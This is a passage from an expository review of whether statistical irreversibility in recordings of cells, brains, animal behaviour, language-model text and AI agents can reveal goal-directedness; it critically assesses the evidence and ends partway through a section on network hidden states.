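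An irreversibility value in bits per second therefore means little without the estimator, its settings, the sampling interval and the length of the record. It is reasonable to compare one system under two conditions if all of these stay the same, but usually not to compare a value for cells in one paper with a value for brains in another.

The choice of estimator hardly affects the comparison between minimum and actual energy use. Using the lowest or highest estimate instead of the consensus figure would change the implied minimum power by a factor of 25 at most, while the car's actual power use is about 25 orders of magnitude above that minimum. The gap is even larger for public transport in Turin, based on figures from Fu and colleagues. Differences between morning and afternoon commuting give an irreversibility of about 0.0003 bits per second, while the vehicles use about 21 megawatts,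 roughly 31 orders of magnitude above the implied minimum.

Because of such gaps, Fu and colleagues advise judging the statistic by whether the recorded variables are those the system's purpose concerns. A neuron plausibly exists to produce or carry spikes, and a clock to produce a regular signal, so recording the spikes or ticks directly measures what each system is for. A bacterium, however, rotates its flagella to swim, and more irreversible rotation would not make it swim better.

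Following this advice requires some idea of what the goal is, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect unknown goals. Position would be a better variable than engine revolutions for working out where the Subaru was going, but an observer would think to record it only if they already suspected that cars have destinations. Estimating irreversibility does not require knowing a system's objective, but the choice of what to record may depend on a guess about it. If the guess is wrong, the irreversibility can be well above the noise floor and still have nothing to do with the goal.

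## What has been found in cells, animals and brains?

Researchers have looked for an arrow of time in systems as small as a single flagellum and as large as the human brain, and they have usually found one. Most use one estimator to compare the same system under several conditions, so disagreements between estimators matter less. A harder problem is that a drug, a task or an anaesthetic changes several things at once, so a higher reading could mean that the system is using more energy, is more active or is pursuing a goal.

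### Flagella and cilia

Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, studied two hair-like structures, the flagellum that the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* beats to swim and the primary cilium that sticks out from kidney cells and responds to mechanical force. The flagellum is obviously driven, but according to *Large-scale violation of detailed balance in biological systems*, an earlier conference abstract on the same two structures, the cilium's movements are difficult to tell from Brownian motion.

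Their method, probability flux analysis, describes the shape in each frame of a film as a mixture of a few standard bends. The amounts of any two bends give a point in a plane. Dividing the plane into boxes and counting how often the point crosses between them in each direction shows whether it circulates. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017), a review, explains that velocities at this scale usually relax too quickly for video to capture. The data therefore contain only positions, so no variable has to change sign when the film is reversed.

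Both structures violated detailed balance, even the cilium, which moves without a regular rhythm. The method can therefore detect driving that is not visible by eye, but it does not detect a goal. *Methods and Measures for Investigating Microscale Motility* describes the *Chlamydomonas* flagellum in this work as isolated, so it had no alga to propel, yet its shapes still circulated. This circulation requires fuel and working motors, but not a destination. In the cilium, circulation is even less clearly related to function, because it does not obviously help the cilium sense a force.

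A structure can be active even if no current is found. *Broken Detailed Balance of Filament Dynamics in Active Networks* (2016) models a flexible fibre in a mesh of molecular motors. Currents appear among the fibre's bends only if the motors drive several bends at once and those bends relax at different speeds. The pattern of currents depends on where the motors pull, so it should cancel in an average over many fibres, according to the paper. The averaged record would then satisfy detailed balance even though motors were driving every fibre.

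Wan and Goldstein (2018), in *Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism*, studied a whole organism, an alga with eight flagella. It swims forwards, has sudden "shocks" in which the flagella reverse their beat, and stops for long periods. They treated these gaits as states and calculated statistical entropy production from the net cycles among them. This measures what the alga does rather than how its machinery moves, so it is closer to a test for goals. But a preferred order of gaits would give a positive result whether or not the alga was moving towards a goal. An experimenter would also need to know whether the order changes when there is something to approach or escape.

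### Drugs and the cell cortex

The cortex of an animal cell is a thin mesh of protein fibres beneath its outer membrane. Motor proteins pull on the fibres, which the cell continually takes apart and rebuilds. Both processes use ATP. In *Time irreversibility, entropy production and effective temperature are independently regulated*, Narinder and Fischer-Friedrich (2024) embedded an atomic force microscope's tip, a fine probe on a flexible arm, in the cortex of human cells they had halted during division. They recorded the tip's position 100 times a second for 400 seconds.

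They obtained three quantities from these experiments. The effective temperature is how hot a passive material would have to be for the tip to fluctuate as much as it did. To find the physical entropy production, they also oscillated the arm, measured how the cortex responded, and compared that response with the spontaneous fluctuations. They calculated the statistical irreversibility from the tip's recorded motion alone. They repeated the measurements with low doses of the drugs latrunculin, which slows the rebuilding of fibres, and blebbistatin, which weakens the motors.

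| Cells | Effective temperature | Physical entropy production (nats per second) | Statistical irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | About 100 times the actual temperature | 19.58 | Highest |
| Latrunculin | Largely unchanged | 5.51 | Lower (p = 0.047) |
| Blebbistatin | Significantly lower | 2.94 | Lower (p = 0.029) |

The effective temperature was therefore a poor guide to the other two quantities. Latrunculin barely changed it but reduced physical entropy production by 72%. The reason is that latrunculin makes the cortex behave more like a solid, and a solid stores the energy of a movement and gives it back instead of turning it into heat. In the formula that Narinder and Fischer-Friedrich use, dissipation at each frequency is proportional to:

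(T_eff − T) / (1 + (G′/G″)²)

T_eff is the effective temperature and T is the actual temperature. G′ measures how solid the material is, and G″ measures how fluid it is. If G′/G″ rose from 1 to 2, for example, dissipation would fall by 60% with no change in effective temperature.

These entropy production figures cover only the movement of the tip. At body temperature, 19.58 nats per second is about 8 × 10^-20 watts, roughly the energy from using one ATP molecule per second, and the whole cell uses far more.

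A single Gaussian variable cannot show an arrow of time, but the tip's position is not Gaussian. The cortex pushes the tip outwards in sudden bursts of about 10 nanometres, and the tip then relaxes over about 1.5 seconds. Inward bursts are about half as large and more symmetric in time. The outward bursts resemble the bumped ball in a bowl, and again the tip can gradually return without anything detecting and correcting an error.

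Narinder and Fischer-Friedrich also built a model of the tip, which shows how a more active cell could have a lower irreversibility reading. Larger asymmetric bursts made the simulated record more irreversible. Stronger random noise, which they also attribute to cell activity, made the tip fluctuate more but obscured the bursts, so the record became less irreversible.

The experiment shows that motors and the rebuilding of fibres contribute to irreversibility, but it does not test whether the cortex is holding a state. Dividing cells maintain a nearly spherical shape, so one could test for active maintenance by disturbing them and checking whether cells with lower irreversibility readings recover that shape less well.

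### The human brain at rest and at work

Lynn and colleagues analysed brain scans of 590 adults at rest and during seven tasks, which involved emotional processing, working memory, social inference, language, matching relations, gambling and movement. Statistical irreversibility was significantly above the noise floor in every setting, though only by a small margin at rest. In the movement task it was about 20 times the resting value.

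To look at the net flows directly, the researchers reduced the activity of the 100 brain regions to two combined variables, which captured just over 30% of the variance. At rest, the net flows between different parts of the plane formed by these two variables were weak. During the gambling task, in which people guessed cards for money, the flows were nearly ten times as strong and formed a clear loop.

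Across the eight settings, irreversibility rose with how often people had to respond physically, by 0.07 ± 0.03 bits per response. The correlation was 0.77, but from only eight points. Within the working-memory task, Lynn and colleagues compared an easy and a hard version that required equally frequent responses. Irreversibility was about twice as high in the hard version, an increase of 0.02 bits per second, which implies roughly 0.02 for the easy version and 0.04 for the hard one.

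They ran several checks on these results:

- Shuffling the readings in time removed the currents.
- The probabilities of the different brain states did not change detectably during the scans, so a one-off relaxation is an unlikely explanation.
- Neither head movement nor the variance of the signals was significantly correlated with irreversibility across the tasks.
- Rest had the lowest value and the movement task the highest for every number of clusters they tried, from 3 upwards.
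- Estimates based on longer sequences of states, up to six readings, gave the same order of tasks.

Sparse data weaken the last check. With 8 clusters there are 262,144 possible sequences of six readings, but each task had only about 104,000 readings in all. Many sequences appeared without their reversals, and Lynn and colleagues set the terms for these sequences to zero.

Lynn and colleagues also estimated irreversibility separately for each person, using three clusters because there were too few data for more. Irreversibility again rose with the rate of physical responses. In the memory task, people who made more errors tended to have higher irreversibility, which they interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. But the correlation was 0.14, so error rate accounts for about 2% of the variation in irreversibility between people.

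The scans do not measure energy use. An irreversibility of 0.04 bits per second implies a minimum power of about 10^-22 watts, some 23 orders of magnitude below what a brain uses. Lynn and colleagues leave open whether large-scale irreversibility varies with the brain's metabolism.

The currents also partly follow the sequence of stimuli in a task. In five of the tasks that used pictures, the strongest currents involved states with high activity in visual regions. These currents were weak in the language task, where people only listened. A brain that passively followed the experimenter's sequence might show some of the same pattern.

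Blood flow is another possible explanation. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity by several seconds. If the blood supply responds more slowly in one region than in another, a signal common to both will consistently appear later in the slower region's recording. The recordings would then show an arrow of time even if the neural activity had none, and a task that drives both regions strongly would make the effect larger.

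Other analyses of the same tasks also find more irreversibility during them than at rest, but Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues report that different methods rank the seven tasks differently. The evidence for a difference between task and rest is therefore stronger than the evidence that one kind of thinking is more irreversible than another.

### Loops from random connections

Lynn and colleagues also asked whether large loops need any large-scale organization. They used an asymmetric Ising model, a network of units that are each up or down. At every step, each unit adds up the influences of the others and tends to move in the direction of the total. The temperature setting controls how often it moves the other way. In the usual Ising model, any two units influence each other equally, so the network satisfies detailed balance. In the asymmetric version, unit A can influence unit B more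 than B influences A.

Two units are enough to show the effect. Suppose A copies B's last state, and B takes the opposite of A's last state. If both start up, the pair goes to up-down, down-down, down-up and back to up-up. With influences of strength 1 and a temperature of 1, each unit follows its rule 88% of the time, and the irreversibility is 4.4 bits per step. At a temperature of 10, each unit follows its rule 55% of the time, and the irreversibility falls to 0.06 bits per step.

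Lynn and colleagues simulated 100 units, to match the 100 brain regions, and drew every influence between them at random. They then analysed the network in the same way as the brain scans. It showed clear loops at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, but weak currents at 10. The difference resembles the one between gambling and rest, although the network had no task, no reward and no design beyond random numbers.

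This is some of the best evidence against interpreting the brain results as signs of goals. Connections between neurons and between brain regions are asymmetric, so stronger interactions should produce stronger loops whatever the activity is for. The model shows that the loops need no further explanation, though it does not prove that stronger interactions cause them in the brain.

High entropy production can also have different causes within the same network. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of the asymmetric Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* analyses this type of randomly connected network mathematically. Neurons that repeatedly fire in a precise order should produce a lot of entropy, but a network without such sequences can too if it is close to a phase transition, where its behaviour changes in kind. The paper recommends using several thermodynamic quantities to tell these cases apart.

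### Waking, sleep and anaesthesia

Irreversibility also tends to be higher in waking brains than in unconscious ones. *Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2020) tested this with electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains, during sleep and under propofol, ketamine, and ketamine combined with medetomidine. It also used brain scans of people in deep sleep and under propofol. It concludes that large-scale departure from equilibrium is a robust signature of consciousness.

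*The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* compared five states, from wakefulness through slow-wave sleep to deep anaesthesia. Irreversibility was highest in wakefulness, fell as brain activity became more synchronized, and was lowest in deep anaesthesia. It also varied most between brain areas during wakefulness.

Fruit flies also show the effect. In *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), recordings from their brains had higher statistical irreversibility when the flies were awake than under anaesthetic. Causal irreversibility, which compares the memory needed to predict a record with the memory needed to retrodict it, was close to zero in both states. The awake flies' recordings therefore showed no sign, at the time scales studied, that goal-directed systems are easier to predict than to retrodict.

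All of these results concern average differences between states, but a detector also has to classify individual recordings. Simpler measures that ignore the direction of time can do this to some extent. *An electrophysiological marker of arousal level in humans* used the spectral slope, which describes how quickly the strength of brain waves falls off at higher frequencies. Reversing a recording leaves its spectral slope unchanged. In 18 patients, the slope distinguished wakefulness from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, with 76% accuracy, compared with 62% for the strength of slow brain waves. For comparison, experts who score sleep recordings by eye agree with one another about 80% of the time.

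Irreversibility may therefore change only because other features of the recording do. If a brain went through the same loops in sleep as in waking, but at half the speed, its irreversibility per second would halve even though each loop was just as irreversible. More noise in the recording could also lower the estimate. To show that irreversibility carries information of its own, a study would have to predict the brain's state more accurately from irreversibility and the spectrum together than from the spectrum alone.

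The small number of animals is another limit. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) describes Neurotycho, a public collection of recordings from four male monkeys awake, asleep and under the same anaesthetics. Many hours of recording do not make the sample larger than four, and separate papers that use the collection do not provide independent evidence about monkeys in general.

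Some doubts concern how entropy production is calculated. *Entropy production and irreversibility in the linearized stochastic Amari neural model* (Lucente, Gradenigo and Salasnich, 2025) examines a standard model of activity spreading across the cortex. The original equations contain no noise, so a modeller has to add some before calculating entropy production. Whether the resulting model is at equilibrium depends on how the chosen noise relates to the connections. Lucente et al. argue that computing entropy production from data always requires assumptions about the underlying model, even when it is done by counting transitions.

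The pattern has exceptions. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues list studies that found lower irreversibility under psychedelic drugs, although people who take these drugs normally remain conscious. They also cite evidence that its level differs from normal in six neurological and psychiatric disorders, among them epilepsy, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Irreversibility changes in too many conditions to be a specific measure of consciousness.

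The fall in cortical irreversibility is even less specific to goals. Waking differs from anaesthesia in arousal, sensory input, movement and memory, as well as in whether the animal is pursuing anything. A sleeping animal still regulates its temperature, breathing and blood chemistry. If cortical irreversibility measured goal-directedness in the broad sense, such a large fall would be hard to explain while this regulation continues.

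### What a mouse does next

Behaviour is a more natural place to look for goals than the brain. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, treat it as a sequence of "syllables", short stereotyped actions such as walking or sniffing. A mouse's next syllable depends on its present one and on a longer-lasting internal state. Recent work finds that a Markov chain conditioned on both describes the sequence accurately.

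Detailed balance has been proposed as a null hypothesis for behaviour without a characteristic order. A courting male fruit fly, by contrast, usually faces the female, taps her abdomen, extends a wing and then sings, a sequence that would look odd played backwards.

Vastola and Rajan applied the Schnakenberg formula to a model that other researchers had fitted to mice moving freely in an open area. The model has five internal states, called grooming, local investigation, social engagement and two kinds of exploratory locomotion. The statistical irreversibility was above zero in all five states, and about twice as high in social engagement as in the others. They call it unsurprising that behaviour is somewhat irreversible, and conclude that how irreversible it is depends on context.

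Grooming and investigating an object are both directed at a result, as approaching another mouse seems to be, but neither state has an unusually high value. A goal therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the high value for social behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the other mouse moves and reacts, which may impose an order on the encounter, much as a series of pictures does on the visual regions of a brain.

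Pace could also contribute to the difference, as it could in the comparison between waking and sleep. Dividing by the number of syllables would show how much remains.

A low value also does not mean that behaviour is disorganized. Vastola and Rajan mention blowflies, which alternate between two kinds of grooming movement in a stereotyped way. A record of only two alternating states has no arrow of time, however predictable it is, so the measure would be zero even for an animal that pursued a goal by going back and forth, such as a bird carrying food to its nest.

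### Equal activity, with and without a goal

To separate goals from activity, an experimenter would need to compare a system that pursues a goal with an equally active one that does not. The working-memory comparison by Lynn and colleagues comes closest to matching activity. In the easy version of the task, people watch for a fixed target; in the hard version, they decide whether each item matches the one two places earlier. Physical responses were equally frequent in both versions, so movement cannot easily explain why irreversibility doubled.

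But people had a goal in both versions, which was to answer correctly. The versions differed in how much people had to remember and update, and probably in how hard they tried. The result is therefore evidence that mental work affects irreversibility, not that having a goal does. Equal numbers of button presses also don't guarantee equal brain activity.

Ishihara and Shimazaki (2025), in *State-space kinetic Ising model reveals task-dependent entropy flow*, come closer to varying the goal itself. They analysed recordings of 37 mice that saw the same images under two conditions. In the active condition, a mouse could earn water by licking when the image changed. In the passive condition, the experimenters replayed the images with no reward and nothing to lick.

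Ishihara and Shimazaki took the 80 most active neurons recorded in each mouse's primary visual cortex and fitted an asymmetric Ising model to their activity in the 750 milliseconds after an image appeared. Because firing changes quickly in this period, they let the model's influences vary over time instead of assuming a steady state. They then calculated the entropy flow, which compares the probability of each step with that of its reverse. At steady state, this equals the model's statistical irreversibility.

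Total entropy flow in the visual cortex was lower in the active condition (p = 0.012), whereas it should have been higher if pursuing a reward made the cortex more irreversible. The neurons also fired less in that condition. To remove the effect of firing rates, Ishihara and Shimazaki shuffled each neuron's trials, which preserves its average response but breaks its connection with the other neurons. They then subtracted the entropy flow of the shuffled data from that of the original. The remainder, which reflects the neurons' influences on one another, did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.14).

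They interpret this as a sign of efficiency, since the neurons produced about the same entropy flow from their interactions while firing less. Mice that performed the task better also tended to show a larger increase in entropy flow per unit of firing when engaged. The correlation was weaker and not significant in the shuffled data. Aguilera and colleagues analysed the same recordings and found that a lower bound on entropy production per spike was higher in the active condition.

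But dividing by the number of spikes does not make the two conditions comparable. If the total stays the same while the neurons fire less, the amount per spike rises even if the goal has no effect of its own. The correlation with performance is harder to explain by lower firing, but Ishihara and Shimazaki acknowledge that it could reflect attention or arousal.

They found a clearer difference when they weakened all the fitted influences in the model at once. Over a range of weaker settings, interactions contributed more to the entropy flow in the active condition. This difference was in hypothetical networks derived from the recordings, not in the activity the electrodes measured. The model also assumes that neurons influence one another only in pairs and all update at the same moment. In a test on simulated neurons with more complex interactions, the model failed to reproduce how many neurons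 fired together.

An analyst could improve the comparison by estimating irreversibility only from trials in which firing rates, pupil size and running speed were similar across the two conditions. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that engagement has an effect. It would still be hard to call the passive mice a goal-free control group, because a mouse with no reward to earn may be looking for a way out, and its body is regulating itself throughout.

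## What does irreversibility measure in a language model's text?

Researchers can calculate the probability of a sequence of text from a language model, whereas with recordings of a brain or an animal they have to estimate the probability of each sequence of states, usually from too little data. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) uses this to define an entropy production for text, which measures statistical irreversibility. The experiments so far concern the order of events in short stories rather than the goals of the model that processes them.

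### Two passes through one model

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a summary of all the tokens so far and uses it to assign a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the probability of the whole text.

To find the irreversibility of a text, Sagawa runs it through the model, runs the same tokens through in reverse order, and subtracts:

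σ(text) = ln P(text) − ln P(reversed text)

If σ is 3 nats, the model assigns the original text about 20 times the probability of its reversal. σ can be negative for a single text, but its average over texts the model generates can't be, because that average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of those texts and their reversals. The same comparison gave 1 bit per unit time for the three-state ring, but here it gives a total for a text of limited length. Dividing that total by the number of tokens gives a rate in nats per token.

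The model gives the probability of each token given everything before it, however rare the text, so these probabilities don't have to be estimated by counting sequences. Counting would be hopeless for text, because GPT-2, the small 2019 model that Sagawa uses first, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^14 three-token sequences. The summary is fully determined by the text, so there are no hidden random states to average over. The only sampling error comes from which texts the model happens to generate. For 120-token texts from GPT-2, the average settled by about 500 texts.

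These probabilities are exact for the model but not for English. The term "entropy production" can also mislead, because Moslonka and colleagues use "entropy production rate" for the average uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions, which is closer to an entropy rate and does not involve reversing the text.

### Tokens or sentences

Reversing "This is a book" gives "book a is This". GPT-2 assigns such strings extremely low probability, so the token-level irreversibility of its own texts is well above zero. This mostly reflects English word order, which is present whatever the text describes.

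Sagawa therefore also reverses the order of sentences but keeps the word order within each one. With blocks of three tokens, the sequence a b c d e f becomes d e f a b c. The text has to end with sentence-final punctuation so reversing it twice restores the original. The analyst has to choose what counts as the reverse, as with the walkers in the street film.

Irreversibility values for GPT-2's own texts were far smaller at the sentence level than at the token level. Blocks of a fixed number of tokens gave higher values than whole sentences of similar length, as expected if cutting a sentence in the middle breaks its grammar. The average value fell as the blocks grew longer.

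One of Sagawa's test texts has four sentences about a glass, which slips out of Alice's hand, falls, breaks and leaves a stain on the floor. Reversed by sentence, it begins with the stain and ends with the slip. Every sentence is still good English, but effects now come before their causes. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Sentence | Log-probability in the original order (nats) | Log-probability in the reversed order (nats) |
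|---|---|---|
| The glass slipped | −30 | −25 |
| The glass fell | −10 | −13 |
| The glass broke | −12 | −15 |
| The glass left a stain | −28 | −31 |
| Whole text | −80 | −84 |

The slip is easier to predict in the reversed order because it comes after three sentences about the glass. The other three sentences are harder to predict, and the total log-probability is 4 nats lower in the reversed order, so the original order is about 55 times as likely. The text has about 33 tokens, so σ is about 0.12 nats per token.

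### Causal and non-causal texts

To test whether sentence reversal detects the order of events, Sagawa gave the same prompt to five language models. Each wrote 100 causal texts like the one about the glass, and 100 non-causal texts, such as four unrelated facts about a library. All had four sentences in the simple past, each beginning with the same noun phrase, and the prompt prohibited pronouns and connecting words. GPT-2 then scored every text. Sagawa repeated the scoring with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 32 times as many parameters.

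The table gives the rank correlation between text type and σ per token. It is the share of causal/non-causal pairs in which the causal text scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Texts written by | Sentences reversed, GPT-2 | Sentences reversed, Qwen3 | Tokens reversed, GPT-2 | Tokens reversed, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46* | 0.57* | −0.34* | −0.34* |
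| Claude Fable 5 | 0.27* | 0.38* | −0.20* | −0.32* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26* | 0.44* | 0.10 | 0.19* |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.35* | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 0.09 | 0.16* | −0.46* | −0.24* |

With sentence reversal, causal texts tended to score higher in all five sets. The difference was significant in three sets with GPT-2 and in all five with Qwen3, although the weakest result (p = 0.045) would not be significant after correcting for five tests. With token reversal, the sign of the difference depended on which model wrote the texts, probably because of differences in style.

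The effect is too weak to classify individual texts reliably. A correlation of 0.46 means the causal text scores higher in 73% of pairs, and the best result, 0.57, corresponds to only 78%.

Sagawa does not claim that sentence-level σ is a general measure of causal structure. The prompt alone defined which texts were causal, and the two groups may differ in style. Each set came from a single response by one model, so its texts are not strictly independent. The score does not separate causal dependence from temporal order or storytelling conventions. Because the same event can be described in many ways, comparing exact token sequences may miss irreversibility at the level of meaning.

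### Twenty-four orders and one space

Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, reproduced Sagawa's values for all 1,000 texts and then scored all 24 possible orders of each text's sentences. If the order of a non-causal text is arbitrary, its written order should rank near the middle of the 24. It ranked slightly above the middle on average, and the written order of causal texts ranked much higher. Across five models, the causal order accounted for 71% to 93% of the written order's advantage.

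To address the problem that a prompt had defined the categories, Taguchi also tested two new collections of texts. In each text, either every event had to cause the next or no event could affect another. Two models, both from companies other than the one behind the model that wrote the texts, then checked every text. The causal texts again ranked higher, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.27 in the larger collection and 0.33 to 0.46 in the smaller one.

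The result depends on a space that Sagawa puts in front of every text, which the definition of σ does not mention. GPT-2 treats "The" at the start of a text and "The" after a space as different tokens, and the added space makes all four sentences begin the same way. Without it, moving the first sentence elsewhere creates a token sequence that ordinary text never produces. This penalizes every order that doesn't start with the original first sentence, in both causal and non-causal texts, and the causal share on Sagawa's texts falls to between 10% and 19%.

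Taguchi's first version left out the space and reached the opposite conclusion, and Taguchi has since withdrawn it. Even without the space, most of the effect returns if the analyst rearranges the sentences as ordinary text before converting them to tokens. The finding therefore seems sound, but two odd tokens out of about 59 are enough to hide it.

Taguchi's other test concerns the name "entropy production". Some language models can fill in hidden tokens in any order, so the same model can calculate a text's probability from left to right and from right to left. If the model's probabilities are consistent, the difference between the two results is zero for every text. This difference hardly separated causal from non-causal texts, while sentence reversal separated them clearly in two of the same three models, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.57. Taguchi concludes that separating the two kinds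 of text is not evidence that a quantity is an entropy production.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine Sagawa's definition. The difference between the two filling orders measures how inconsistent a model's probabilities are, and a perfect model would score zero on both the glass and the library. Sagawa's average over a model's own texts measures irreversibility by construction, whether or not it distinguishes between texts. The objection applies more strongly to the test stories, because GPT-2 did not generate them. Their average σ could therefore be negative, and no particular value marks a single story as reversible.

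### Where the irreversibility comes from

Sagawa also splits the average irreversibility into one non-negative contribution per token. Each contribution compares two ways of guessing a token from the text that follows it. One is ideal retrodiction, which infers what probably came before, given how the model generates text. The other is the model's next-token prediction when it is given the text in reverse.

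Sagawa illustrates the gap with the statement "If I don't study, then my mom will get angry." From her anger, one can infer that the speaker probably didn't study. But if the sentence is read in reverse, her anger comes first, and "then I will not study" is an unlikely continuation. Suppose the first probability is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. When she is angry, the contribution is then:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats

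Each contribution has two parts:

- Compression loss is the information about the earlier token that the later text contains but the model's summary of it has dropped. The summary has a fixed size, so it can't keep everything. If it had lost all trace of the mother's mood, and the speaker skips studying on half of all days, the best possible guess would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. That would be a loss of 0.37 nats.
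- Model mismatch is the rest. It arises because the model uses a rule for predicting what comes next to answer a question about what came before. In the 1.76-nat example the summary has lost nothing, so the whole amount is mismatch.

The irreversibility is zero only if the model, reading in reverse, makes ideal retrodictions. Nobody can yet calculate the two parts separately for real language models, because ideal retrodiction requires summing over every possible earlier text. Sagawa suggests approximating ideal retrodiction with a second model that learns to predict backwards from the first model's output.

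### Models that learn to read backwards

In 1951, Claude Shannon compared how well people guessed the next and the previous letter. They found guessing backwards much harder but did only slightly worse at it. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. The backward model's average error was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap grew with the amount of context and usually with the size of the model. In English, the smallest backward model did slightly better than the forward model of the same size.

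In theory, language models should predict text equally well forward and backward, because a text contains the same information in either direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to computational difficulty. They trained models on strings that give two prime numbers and then their product. The forward model has to multiply the primes, while the backward model has to factorize the product, which is much harder. An ideal model would have an error of 17.6 nats per string in either direction. The forward model's error was 22.2 nats and the backward model's was 30.2.

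Comparing a forward model with a backward model measures how hard a process is to learn in each direction, not how irreversible it is. For the three-state ring, both models would learn to predict each jump with an uncertainty of 0.92 bits, so they would show no gap. Sagawa's method, applied to a model of the same ring, would give an irreversibility of about 0.33 bits per jump.

The result also depends on how one trains the backward model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained one model from scratch on text in both directions. Its average error was nearly the same in both directions, and more than half of the texts were easier to predict in reverse. When they continued training an ordinary pretrained model, reversed text remained harder to predict. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that GPT-2 models trained backwards on neuroscience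 papers predicted text less well than forward models but did about as well on a neuroscience benchmark. *LEDOM* (2025) extended the comparison to models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that forward and backward models make systematically different errors.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ask whether an arrow of time in data might be a sign of life or intelligent processing. Their prime-number example is a reason for caution, because arithmetic alone can produce a large gap.

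### Whose arrow of time is it?

A positive σ could reflect the events in a text, the conventions of the language, the model that scores the text or the hardware that runs the model.

The hardware's energy use is the easiest explanation to rule out. GPT-2 did not write the test stories, and its scores for them do not depend on how much electricity a chip uses. For text that a model does generate, Sagawa says the average σ may be a lower bound on the computer's physical entropy production, under certain assumptions. But 0.1 nats per token corresponds to only about 4 × 10^-22 joules at room temperature, and nobody has worked out how close any real machine comes to the bound.

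The score depends on the model as well as the text. On the same stories by GPT-5.4 Pro, replacing GPT-2 with Qwen3 raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.35. A low score may therefore mean that the events have no natural order or that the model fails to detect their order.

The sign of σ may also reflect how people tell stories. They usually recount events in the order they happened, and a model can learn this habit without learning anything about causes. If most of its training texts gave the outcome first, as news reports often do, the sign could change even though glasses broke in the same way. Testing texts whose events have a fixed order in time but do not cause one another would help to distinguish this habit from knowledge of causes, but neither Sagawa nor Taguchi has done so.

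The consistent sign across five writers and two scoring models is still reasonable evidence that σ responds to the order of the events described. But σ does not measure how irreversible those events are. A 200-gram glass that falls one metre releases about 2 joules, most of which ends up as heat. This produces roughly 5 × 10^20 nats of physical entropy, while σ for the story in the invented example is 4 nats.

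### What would bear on the model's goals

The glass story is typical of high-scoring texts, though nobody in it is trying to achieve anything. Both scoring models were trained only to predict text. The experiments therefore show that a model has learned something about the order of events, which it could do without having a goal of its own.

Evidence about goals would have to come from records of what a model does. An experimenter could run the same agent (a language model that acts through software tools) many times in one environment and assign it a goal in only half of the runs. The two groups should be matched for length and number of actions, because more activity could raise irreversibility by itself. The analysis should also separate the agent's actions from the environment's replies, which have a time direction of their own. For example, a file has to exist before anyone can delete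 it, whether or not the agent has a reason to delete it. The analysis should probably ignore the agent's commentary too, since an agent with a goal may just write more about causes and effects.

The closest results suggest that a goal can make an agent look less irreversible. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1, B as 2, and so on) and asked for another such word. They treated each word as a state and counted the transitions. If detailed balance holds, a cycle through any three words should be equally probable in both directions. For GPT-5 Nano, this was true within measurement error for all 140 triplets they could test.

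They also studied an agent that searches for formulas to fit data. They gave each formula a potential, like height on a landscape, and differences in potential correlated strongly (0.92) with the odds of moving one way rather than the other. The agent mostly moved downhill and rarely in circles, so in these terms it resembles a marble in a bowl. However, the triplet test needs every transition to occur in both directions, so it leaves out those seen in only one direction, which could be the most irreversible.

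In *Potential Emergence in LLM Agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) come closer to comparing a model with and without a goal. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward on two tasks: choosing which of eight safety tests to run next, and choosing which of twelve steps to take next in a physics problem. As training went on, a single potential explained the model's choices better. They did not calculate irreversibility, but their formula for ideal training suggests how it should change.

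The reward depends only on the state the agent moves to. Going round a loop of three states collects the same three rewards in either direction, so training changes how often the agent completes the loop but not the odds of going one way rather than the other. In the safety-test task, a strongly trained agent would mostly alternate between the best and second-best states, and a record of two alternating states is statistically the same forwards and backwards. The agent's irreversibility would therefore approach zero even as it pursued the reward more single-mindedly.

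A reward for the moves themselves could have the opposite effect. An agent that earned points for patrolling a set of rooms in a fixed order would follow the loop more consistently, and its irreversibility would rise. An observer who did not know the goal could not predict whether pursuing it would raise or lower the measured irreversibility.

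## Can irreversibility be read from a network's internal states or its training?

If an AI system has a goal, its internal activity might reveal it even when its output does not. To test that activity for irreversibility, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a step. A step could be the arrival of a new input, the passage from one layer of the network to the next, or an update to the weights during training. Each choice gives a different sequence to reverse, and in all of them most steps cannot occur in reverse.

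### Successive hidden states

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes its inputs so far, and updates it with each new input. The reversed trajectory is the same hidden states in the opposite order. To measure irreversibility, the analyst compares the probability of each step with the probability of its reverse, but a deterministic update usually cannot make the reverse step.

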